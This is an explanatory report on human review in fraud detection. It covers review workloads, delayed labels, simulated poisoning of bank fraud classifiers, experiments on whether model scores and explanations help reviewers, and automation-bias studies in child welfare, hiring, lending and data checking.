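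These review times may be far longer than some businesses need. In the experiments by Amarasinghe and colleagues, reviewers averaged 79 seconds when they saw only the transaction data and 51 seconds when they also saw the score. These averages appear to include ten extra minutes for each escalated order. At those speeds, six people could review about 270 to 420 orders an hour, rather than 50. However, only three reviewers took part, and an online order may need less checking than a bank transfer by a customer who has been deceived.

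The simulator also applies one rule to every bank in the country. Some of the money it counts as saved had already left the victim's account when the rule stopped a criminal from moving it on. With three reviewers, the fixed rule stopped 24% of the victims' money at the first transfer and another 27% at a later one. A single bank that adopted the rule could not expect the savings from later transfers.

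Most of the merchant's review work is on false alarms, as its 15% fraud rate implies, and they were about as common in a test on bank data. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) tested six detectors on an Italian bank's transfers, most of them genuine records with artificial frauds added. Between 79% and 88% of the flags were false alarms. The researchers had chosen settings to favour catching fraud.

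The published rates imply roughly 120 to 260 false alarms a day, with about 5% to 10% of all transfers flagged. Carminati and colleagues, who used what appears to be the same bank's data, judged that its staff could inspect about 1% of transfers. The bank would therefore have had to leave most flags unreviewed, or raise its threshold and miss more fraud.

Few studies include both an attacker and a review queue. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) uses public card data to simulate an attacker who adapts to a defender with a limited budget for inspecting alerts. That study and PixSim show how a review process could fail under pressure, but neither is evidence that fraudsters have overloaded a real team.

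### How missed fraud affects the next model

The label "legitimate" in a classifier's training data often means only that nobody has reported a problem yet. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators quickly label those transactions, while labels for the rest arrive later. The system trains one classifier on the investigators' recent decisions and another on the delayed labels, then combines their scores.

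Nguyen and colleagues measured how long the operators of a working card system took to block cards after fraud. The operators blocked only about 1% of affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, about 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days. Some frauds went unsuspected until cardholders reported them weeks after the payment.

How soon victims complain depends partly on how they learn of the fraud. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of victims, found that those alerted by a notification discovered the fraud sooner than those who found it by checking a statement. A bank that sends few notifications may therefore get its labels later.

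The missing labels belong disproportionately to frauds that evaded the classifier, which are the most important ones for retraining it. Suppose that 100 recent orders share a pattern and 20 are fraudulent. An accurate model would score these orders at 0.20 and flag them, since the threshold in the earlier examples is 0.192. But the current model caught only five of the frauds, and nobody has complained about the other 15. If the business retrained now, only 5% of these orders would be labeled as fraud, so the new model would score them at about 0.05 and approve them. Reviewers would then see even fewer of these orders and could correct fewer labels.

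Complaints can eventually break this cycle. Once all 15 victims have reported the fraud, the rate in the data returns to 20%. The business could wait for more complaints before retraining, but its model would then be slower to learn about new kinds of fraud. Some frauds may never get the right label because the victim doesn't notice or report them.

An overloaded team can start the same cycle. If a payment goes through because its alert expired, and the bank records it as legitimate, the next model learns that similar payments are safe. PixSim's losses don't include this effect, because the simulator trains its classifier before the test period and doesn't update it.

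When a business declines a payment, it never sees how the order would have turned out, so it may record a genuine order as fraud and train the next model to decline similar ones. A reviewer's wrong decision can have the same effect.

Delays also make it harder for attackers to learn. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators may still block a card after a payment is accepted, so a fraudster can't be sure that an apparent success is real. Meanwhile, the bank gains evidence from later payments on the card. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model with access to those payments detected fraud better than one that used only earlier ones.

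### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with the training data. Lunghi and colleagues consider it impractical at scale, but they add that models that give extra weight to recent data may be easier to influence.

Paladini and colleagues simulated such an attack on the six detectors. The attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for two months and made transfers from them, trying to steal larger amounts over time. The attacker could not choose the labels, but the bank recorded each accepted fraud as legitimate and used it to retrain the detector every week or two. The bank protected a customer as soon as it flagged a fraudulent transfer from their account.

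The table shows average results over three simulations with retraining every two weeks. The ranges cover different detectors and attack strategies.

| Attacker's knowledge | Customers the bank protected | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None of the detector | 54% to 91% | €42,000 to €350,000 |
| The detector's fields and retraining schedule | 53% to 90% | €50,900 to €388,000 |
| Everything | 0% | €213,000 to €1,029,000 |

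The amount stolen depended heavily on the detector. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector stole €42,000 to €65,000 when the bank used a random forest, and €187,000 to €350,000 when it used a support vector machine with a linear boundary between the two classes. Knowing the detector's fields and schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The 0% protection rate in the last row follows from the design, as it did in Carminati and colleagues' test with full knowledge.

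These totals don't show how much poisoning contributed. Some of the money came from ordinary evasion, which would have worked without any retraining. Accepted frauds also became part of the customer's payment history, and after several large transfers to the same account, even an unchanged model would score the next one as more normal. A comparison with a detector that never retrained during the attack would help separate these effects from poisoning.

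The attack was also small, which is another reason for caution. With limited knowledge, the attacker got an average of 55 to 114 frauds accepted, about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. So few wrong labels could still matter if they were concentrated in one pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did. In most cases, weekly retraining gave about the same results as retraining every two weeks. The clearest exception was the neural network when the attacker knew everything. The attacker then stole up to €914,000 with weekly retraining, compared with at most €555,000 with retraining every two weeks.

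The results also depend on Paladini and colleagues' optimistic assumption that a customer is safe once the detector flags a fraud, because bank staff review the flagged transfers. With about four to eight false alarms for every real fraud, a busy team might approve the fraudulent transfer or reach it too late. The customer would then stay exposed, and the next model could learn from a fraud that the detector had correctly flagged.

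## Do model scores and explanations help reviewers decide?

The earlier estimate that reviewers stop about half of the frauds they see comes from an experiment at the online merchant described in the first section. Researchers gave the merchant's reviewers past orders to judge, sometimes with the classifier's score and sometimes with both the score and an explanation of it. The score made the reviewers faster. Explanations made them more confident, but not measurably better at telling fraudulent orders from genuine ones.

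### How the explanation methods work

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the classifier produces a score, and it usually lists fields with their estimated contributions to that score. The experiments at the merchant tested the explanation methods TreeSHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

TreeSHAP is a fast way to calculate Shapley values for tree ensembles. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here the participants are the fields. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the fields in the set S have their real values and the others take typical ones. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the contribution of field i, out of d fields, as

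φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out field i. In effect, the calculation fills in the real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that field i makes.

The invented model from the second section gives the $240 headphones order a total of −0.90. Take as the typical order one for $100, from an account 200 days old, on a card with no other order in the past day. Its total is −1.90. The explanation has to divide the difference of 1.00 among three fields:

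| Field | Headphones order | Typical order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $240 | $100 | +0.575 |
| Age of account | 12 days | 200 days | +0.250 |
| Other orders on the card in the past day | one | none | +0.175 |

The new account adds 0.10 if the calculation fills it in before the amount and 0.40 if it fills it in afterwards, because a new account raises the model's score more when the order is large. The average of the two is 0.25. TreeSHAP normally compares an order with many past records rather than just one.

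LIME creates thousands of random variations of an order and scores them with the classifier. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation. TreeInterpreter follows the order down each decision tree. Each split leads to a smaller group of training records with a higher or lower share of fraud, and the method credits that change to the field used in the split. It then averages these credits over all the trees.

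The three methods can pick different fields for the same order. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) made their explanations look alike to reviewers by showing the six of 111 fields with the largest contributions, in plain language. Red marked the fields that raised the score and green those that lowered it. LIME's explanations were the most repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 fields, and one field appeared in almost 90% of them.

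### A test in which half the orders were fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues asked three professional reviewers to approve or decline 1,300 real orders from the review band, selected so that half were fraudulent. The reviewers first decided 200 orders using only the transaction data, then 200 using the data and the model score, and finally 900 using the data, the score and an explanation, with 300 orders for each of three explanation methods.

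| What reviewers saw | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Reviewers were about 15 seconds faster when they saw the model's score, but their accuracy fell to roughly what they would have achieved by approving everything. A fall this large would occur about 8% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.08), so the result was significant at the researchers' threshold of 10% but not at the more usual 5%.

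Adding an explanation to the score seems to have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but none of the differences from the score alone was statistically significant, so the recovery may be due to chance.

The reviewers also agreed with each other less when they saw the score. On orders that all three decided, average agreement between two reviewers fell from 77% to 63%, though it was 85% with LIME. The shared orders made up only about an eighth of each sample, and Jesus and colleagues caution that they may be too few to explain much.

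### A larger test at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three reviewers and merchant but made it more like the reviewers' real work. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the actual review band. Reviewers could also escalate an order, which counted as a correct decision. Each of the seven test conditions had 500 orders.

Two of the arms used fake explanations. One listed fields picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed real but irrelevant details, such as the number of cents in the amount or the first letter of the email address. If reviewers did as well with fake explanations as with real ones, any benefit from the real ones would probably come from seeing an explanation at all, not from its content.

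The researchers also measured errors in money. Percent Dollar Regret, or PDR, is the share of possible revenue that reviewers lose through wrong decisions:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × D + α × F] / [(1 + λ) × L]

D is the total value of the legitimate orders that reviewers declined, F the value of the frauds they approved, and L the value of all legitimate orders. As in the first section, β + δλ is 0.8 and a missed fraud costs three times its value (α = 3). Since λ = 3, each legitimate order is worth four times its price, counting the customer's expected later purchases.

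Suppose reviewers decline one of ten legitimate $100 orders and approve a fraudulent $100 order. The wrong decline costs $80 and the missed fraud costs $300, for a total of $380. The possible revenue is 10 × 4 × $100 = $4,000, so the PDR is $380/$4,000, or 9.5%.

The paper gives α as −3, which doesn't fit this formula. With a negative value, missed fraud would count as a gain, and the example would give −5.5%. The minus sign does fit the paper's equivalent definition, one minus the revenue realised divided by the revenue possible, because there a missed fraud is negative revenue. The published results also imply a positive cost. If all orders had the same value, the reviewers' error rates with data only would give a PDR of about 10.5% with α = 3 and about −3% with α = −3. The published figure is 9.5%. (The match with the example is a coincidence.)

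| What reviewers saw | Accuracy | Frauds stopped | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
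| With random fields | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

### What the score changed

This time, reviewers were more accurate with the score. The gain came almost entirely from declining fewer legitimate orders, since they stopped about half of the frauds with or without the score. A missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a wrong decline of the same value, so the PDR fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried other values for the cost coefficients, and no combination produced a significant difference in PDR between any of the arms.

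Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%. If the averages include ten minutes for each escalation, as the method describes, this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order, and the reviewers' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. A business whose senior staff resolve escalations in under ten minutes would therefore save less time by showing the score.

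In every arm, reviewers were less accurate than if they had approved every order, which would have been right about 85% of the time. But their PDR was better in every arm than the figure of about 13% that approving everything would have produced if fraudulent and legitimate orders had similar values.

The merchant's reviewers still made more errors than Zeimarani and colleagues assumed for bank staff in their simulation. They stopped 30% to 49% of frauds, compared with an assumed 50% to 85%, and declined 8% to 19% of legitimate orders, compared with an assumed 3%. Reviewing online orders is a different task from reviewing bank transfers, and the merchant's classifier had already removed the easy cases. But if bank reviewers made errors as often, human review would protect customers less than it did in the simulation.

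### What the explanations changed

None of the real explanations significantly improved accuracy, fraud detection or PDR over the score alone, and they slowed reviewers down. Reviewing a thousand orders would take about 22 hours with data only, 14 with the score, and on average nearly 18 with the score and an explanation.

Reviewers nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of their decision for 12% of orders with data only and 24% with the score. This rose to 27% with TreeSHAP explanations, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase for TreeSHAP was not significant. The extra confidence should have led them to escalate fewer orders, but the escalation rate did not fall significantly.

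The experiment can't rule out that explanations made reviewers miss substantially more fraud. The published rates imply about 75 frauds per arm. Reviewers stopped 49% of frauds with the score alone and 39% across the three arms with real explanations. If we treat each decision as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of 3, so a large benefit seems unlikely.

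Reviewers could tell something was wrong with the fake explanations. They reported less confidence than with real ones and rated the available information much lower, even though they had the same transaction data and score as before. Yet they escalated only 1.2% to 1.6% of the orders with fake explanations, the lowest rates in the experiment, and their accuracy and PDR were about the same as with real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned to ignore the explanations by then.

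Reviewers stopped the smallest share of frauds when they saw fake explanations made of irrelevant details, about 23 of 77, compared with 37 of 75 when they saw the score alone. By a simple test, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But this is one of many possible comparisons among seven arms, and the reviewers saw the fake explanations last, when they may have been tired or more inclined to approve.

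Interviews after the experiment suggest why explanations slow reviewers down. One reviewer stopped using them when they didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. Another read each one and checked it against the data. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that analysts who look for crimes committed by the same offender also frequently check an AI system's suggestions against their traditional methods.

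The fraud reviewers wanted explanations they could verify quickly and information on how accurate similar explanations had been. One also asked for the important facts to appear in a single window to reduce scrolling. That would be a change to the screen layout and would not require an explanation method.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Reviewers were less accurate with the score in the 2021 experiment and more accurate with it in the 2022 experiment. The share of fraud in each sample isn't enough to explain this reversal, although it affects what accuracy measures. If 15% of the orders in 2021 had been fraudulent and reviewers had made errors at the same rates, they would still have been less accurate with the score (72%) than with data only (77%). If half the orders in 2022 had been fraudulent, the same calculation shows that reviewers would still have been more accurate with the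 score (69%) than with data only (65%).

The fraud rate could also have changed how reviewers behaved. In 2021, they approved about 77% of the orders, although half were fraudulent. They were used to a review band where most orders are genuine and may have judged the sample by that experience. With a realistic mix, their expectations would have been closer to the sample's actual fraud rate.

The experiments also differed on escalation, because the 2021 reviewers had to guess on orders they would normally have passed to a colleague. By 2022, the reviewers had already taken part in one such experiment and might have learned to use the score better. The 2021 result could also be due to chance. It had a p-value of 0.08 with 200 orders per condition, compared with 0.03 and 500 orders per condition in 2022. The 2022 experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and more realistic, but a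 single result of that strength is not conclusive.

In all the experiments, reviewers decided faster with the model's score than without it. No explanation method significantly improved their accuracy over the score alone, and reviewers missed at least half of the frauds under every condition.

### What neither experiment could test

Only three people took part, though they were the merchant's entire team of specialised reviewers. The researchers could randomly assign orders to conditions, but not reviewers. Results from three people provide little evidence about whether, for example, a new recruit would benefit more from explanations than an expert.

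Both experiments also ran their stages in a fixed order, from data only to explanations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the score from the effect of practice. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers approved 72% of orders in the first stage, 81% in the second, 82% to 85% with real explanations and about 86% with fake ones. They may have become more lenient over time, whatever information they saw. Practice could also account for part of the time saved with the score, but it can't easily explain why explanations, which came later, slowed reviewers down.

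One reviewer described the experiment as much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. A heavier workload might make reviewers rely more on the score. Reviewers also got no feedback on their mistakes, and regular feedback might teach them which explanations deserve attention.

All the orders came from one merchant in autumn 2019. The researchers did not alter any of them to mislead the classifier, so the results don't show how reviewers would cope with an attack. A fraudster who changes a field to lower the score also changes the explanation, which might then show the altered field in green as a reason to approve.

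Both experiments also involved researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. In a related paper, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) report that explanations based on Shapley values did not improve decisions on alerts in their earlier user study. They propose showing similar past cases and their outcomes instead. Four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, rated this display 5.6 out of 7 for usefulness. However, the researchers estimated its effect on decisions with simulated users, and the experiments at the merchant show that reviewers' opinions can differ greatly from their results.

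### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested professional fraud or money-laundering reviewers on real cases with and without language-model explanations. The closest recent experiment, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the missing fields. Feedzai researchers ran this experiment too, and Jesus took part in all three studies, so it is not independent of the earlier work.

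The experiment had 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 decisions. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, and the others concerned loans, income and health risks in pregnancy. Participants always saw the model's score but saw an explanation for only some cases, which allowed a direct comparison of decisions made with and without explanations.

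None of the eight explanation versions significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. The version participants found clearest had the highest estimated accuracy, with odds of a correct decision 19% higher than without an explanation, but the estimate is imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for their accuracy with this version would run from about 76% to 87%.

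Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated on fewer fields, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use. The researchers analysed all the datasets and participants together, so their main results do not isolate the effect on professional analysts reviewing payments.

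A study of cybersecurity alerts had more encouraging results. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify alerts with four kinds of display:

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 65% | 18.4 |
| A short written rationale from a language model | 71% | 16.7 |
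| A statement of what would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 |

The confidence display is roughly equivalent to a score, so this result suggests that explanations can help in some settings. They may help by giving analysts useful facts. For example, an analyst who reads that an alert would have mattered less if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats also learns that the address is on that list. The fraud reviewers, by contrast, already had the transaction's details in front of them.

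The evidence is weaker than it may look in the table. Each participant classified only four alerts with each display, for a total of 96 decisions per display. Some of the alerts were artificial, half of the participants were students, and nobody worked without help from the model. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary. Novices tended to trust the written rationales too much.

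Banks have begun to use language models for this purpose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. TreeSHAP finds the ten fields that contributed most to an account's score, and a language model turns them into a short report. A contribution of +0.34 from a ratio of recent to long-term deposits might become "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline".

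Three analysts used the system for a month and confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's previous rules. The bank had also replaced those rules with a new classifier, so the increase doesn't show that the written reports helped. The analysts themselves decided which alerts counted as confirmed, so a persuasive but misleading report could also have raised the figure. They said the reports took less effort than charts of Shapley values, but the researchers did not compare the analysts' accuracy or speed with and without the reports.

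The language models also made mistakes. Evaluators rated the factual accuracy of the three models the bank considered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average scores were 2.6, 3.7 and 4.2. Common errors included misreading the ratio of money received to money paid out and exaggerating a field's contribution, occasionally by a factor of ten. A reviewer who saw only the written report might not notice these errors.

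Other researchers are trying to make such reports easier to check. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, require a language model to cite its evidence on money-laundering alerts and to list separately any evidence against its conclusion. They also test whether the model's recommendation and reasons change sensibly when a case is altered in small, plausible ways. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) aims to let an auditor reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and rules led to a decision. These features could help a bank find faulty explanations, but even a well-documented explanation may not improve a reviewer's decision.

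All 20 alerts in OCBC's test concerned confirmed mules, so the accuracy ratings don't show how the language models would describe an innocent customer. A fluent account of why such a customer looks suspicious could make a false alarm harder for reviewers to recognise.

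## Do reviewers notice when a score is wrong?

The merchant's reviewers saw only the classifier's normal scores, but researchers have studied wrong or unstable recommendations in other fields, including child welfare, recruitment, lending and university admissions.

A score is wrong if the system calculated it from false data, or if orders with that score turn out to be fraudulent far more or less often than it predicts. A single bad outcome does not make it wrong. If 15% of orders with a score of 0.15 are fraudulent, the score is accurate even for the fraudulent ones. A recommendation to approve or decline is easier to judge, because a single outcome shows whether it was right.

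### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person acts on an incorrect flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct recommendations, typically after seeing the system make mistakes.

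Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. In the invented example below, three reviewers each judge 100 orders, helped by a system whose recommendation is right for 80 of them.

| Reviewer | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Accuracy | Accuracy if 40 recommendations are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 72.5% |
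| C | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 80% |

Reviewer A adds nothing to the system, while C corrects most of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 16 correct recommendations. A manager who looked only at accuracy would rate them equally. The last column shows the results if an attack or a fault doubles the number of wrong recommendations and the reviewers keep the same habits.

### A fault in child-welfare risk scores

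Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from its records. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

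The county later discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zero instead of the correct value. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers used the tool. With it, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory mark under the recalculated scores, up from 58% before. But they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others.

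Workers corrected scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. When a call should have received the mandatory mark, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. They were less likely to investigate a call whose score was too high, but only if the score was in the highest range. Even then, they investigated most of the calls that were mistakenly given the mandatory mark, although some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

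The recalculated score is an estimate of risk, so call workers who departed from the displayed score were not necessarily right. Later decisions by the social workers who visited the families provide a partial check. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real risks, though the comparison leaves out the calls they did not investigate.

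The study measured workers' decisions, not whether they noticed the fault. A worker who judged each call on its facts and gave the score little weight would have made much the same decisions, even without noticing the fault.

### Would a fraud reviewer have the same information?

The call workers heard each caller's account and could read the county's records directly. The fault affected the calculation of the score but not these records. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both points likely reasons for the result, and ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

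A fraud reviewer has some of this. If a faulty query gave the classifier zero past orders for a three-year-old account, a reviewer at the merchant could see dozens in the account's history. The nearest equivalent to what the caller says is a conversation with the customer, which normally requires an escalation. The merchant's reviewers seldom escalated, so they made nearly all decisions using only the information on the screen.

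In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested scores that were unstable but not known to be wrong. They trained two similarly accurate models for a selective US university and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. On a scale of 1 to 10, the two models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average.

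Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21, 95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1 points). Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a relative increase of about a quarter is still within the interval. The officers also had recommendation letters that neither model had used, and they did not handle applications according to a score threshold. At the merchant, a similar change in score might keep an order from reaching a reviewer at all.

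### Recruiters with better and worse recommendations

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick the applicants with enough mathematical ability. The applications came from survey data that included test results, so each decision had a known right answer. He randomly assigned the recruiters to receive either no recommendations or recommendations from a system that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was, could practise with it, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

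The table combines the published averages and estimated effects for the 32 applications that counted. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Accuracy of recommendations | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 72% | 20 | – | – | – |
| 75% | 75% | 30 | 53% | 69% | 5% |
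| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% | 78% | 48% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% | about 85% | – |

The calculation works because a recruiter who rejects a wrong yes-or-no recommendation makes the right decision. If h is the recruiters' accuracy, p the accuracy of the recommendations and f the share followed, then the share of all applications on which recruiters rejected wrong advice is

(h + 1 − p − f) / 2

For the 85% system, this is (0.744 + 0.15 − 0.739) / 2, or about 7.8% of applications. The system was wrong on 15%, so recruiters corrected about half of its mistakes. The 5% figure for the less accurate system may be unreliable. Recruiters without help got 28% of decisions wrong, so they are unlikely to have recognised nearly every mistake in the advice.

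Dell'Acqua concludes that better recommendations can make people less attentive and their decisions worse. The evidence for worse decisions is weak. Recruiters using the 75% and 85% accurate systems differed in accuracy by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, recruiters using the less accurate system scored higher (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

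Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the less accurate system. But those with the 85% system took about as long as those with no recommendations, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped working. A more accurate system also probably makes its mistakes on harder cases, so people might miss more of them even when paying full attention.

With the 85%-accurate system, these recruiters rejected correct recommendations on about 18% of all applications and followed wrong ones on about 7%. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time. Most of their errors came from algorithm aversion, which the study's title would not lead a reader to expect.

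### Loan officers and data checkers

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. The evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants, and some also saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen overrides, and that frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. A hypothetical example is a recommendation that cited mostly favourable facts about an applicant but advised rejection. Showing the rationale did not greatly increase the number of overrides but made them more selective. The collaboration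 reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lu gives no effect sizes in the interview, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so they could control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures against the original tables. The analysis used the last seven, of which four were wrong.

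How often people caught an error depended strongly on its type. They caught 82% of miscopied numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of the errors they could identify only by applying the definitions in the instructions, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules.

Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark the error. Those who had to type in corrections rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a more detailed analysis found no difference in accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss that the extra work made people more likely to accept wrong figures.

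Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants answered the survey that measured them, so scepticism may not be the cause.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | What people could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Seldom by much | The call and county records | Workers followed wrong scores less often |
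| Lee and colleagues | Unknown | The whole application | The score shown made no significant difference |
| Dell'Acqua | 15% or 25% | The job application | Recruiters rejected much good advice |
| Wang and colleagues | Seldom, according to Lu | The loan application | Selective overrides helped |
| Beck and colleagues | 57% | The original table | Detection ranged from 31% to 82% by type of error |

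Independent information explains much of this. The call workers and admissions officers both had sources that the model had not used or that the fault had not affected. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The 10% who did better were more likely to use relevant information of their own.

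However, reviewers can miss errors even when they have the relevant information. Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment could see the original table, but most missed errors that depended on the definitions. Similarly, a fraud reviewer may see a delivery address without knowing that a criminal group has used it before.

The evidence on incentives is thinner. Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from offering half of their participants a bonus, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%. All of Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus, so his experiment can't show what difference the bonus made. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender and found that loan officers added more to profits when they had collected information that was hard to put into numbers, and less when their interests conflicted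 with the lender's. The second finding suggests that a reviewer whose manager rewards only speed may be a less useful check on the score, but nobody seems to have tested this in fraud review.

Workload probably matters too. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, even the small burden of extra typing reduced corrections. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. None of the five studies randomly varied the number of cases people handled, so they can't show how much worse reviewers get as the queue grows.

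The error rate affects both how much attention people pay and how much overriding helps. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong recommendations and overturns a tenth of the right ones. If 250 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer corrects 125 mistakes and introduces 75. If only ten are wrong, the reviewer corrects five and introduces 99. This may be why frequent disagreement with the algorithm hurt the loan decisions, where the algorithm was already accurate.

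The error rate at which overriding saves money changes when mistakes have unequal costs. With the merchant's cost estimates and orders of similar value, the same reviewer would save money by overriding recommendations to approve if more than about 5% of them were wrong. Beck and colleagues' participants faced errors in more than half of the figures that counted. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, except those given the near-perfect system, faced errors in at least 15% of recommendations. Neither experiment shows how well people detect errors that occur once in a hundred cases.

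### Errors that an attacker chooses

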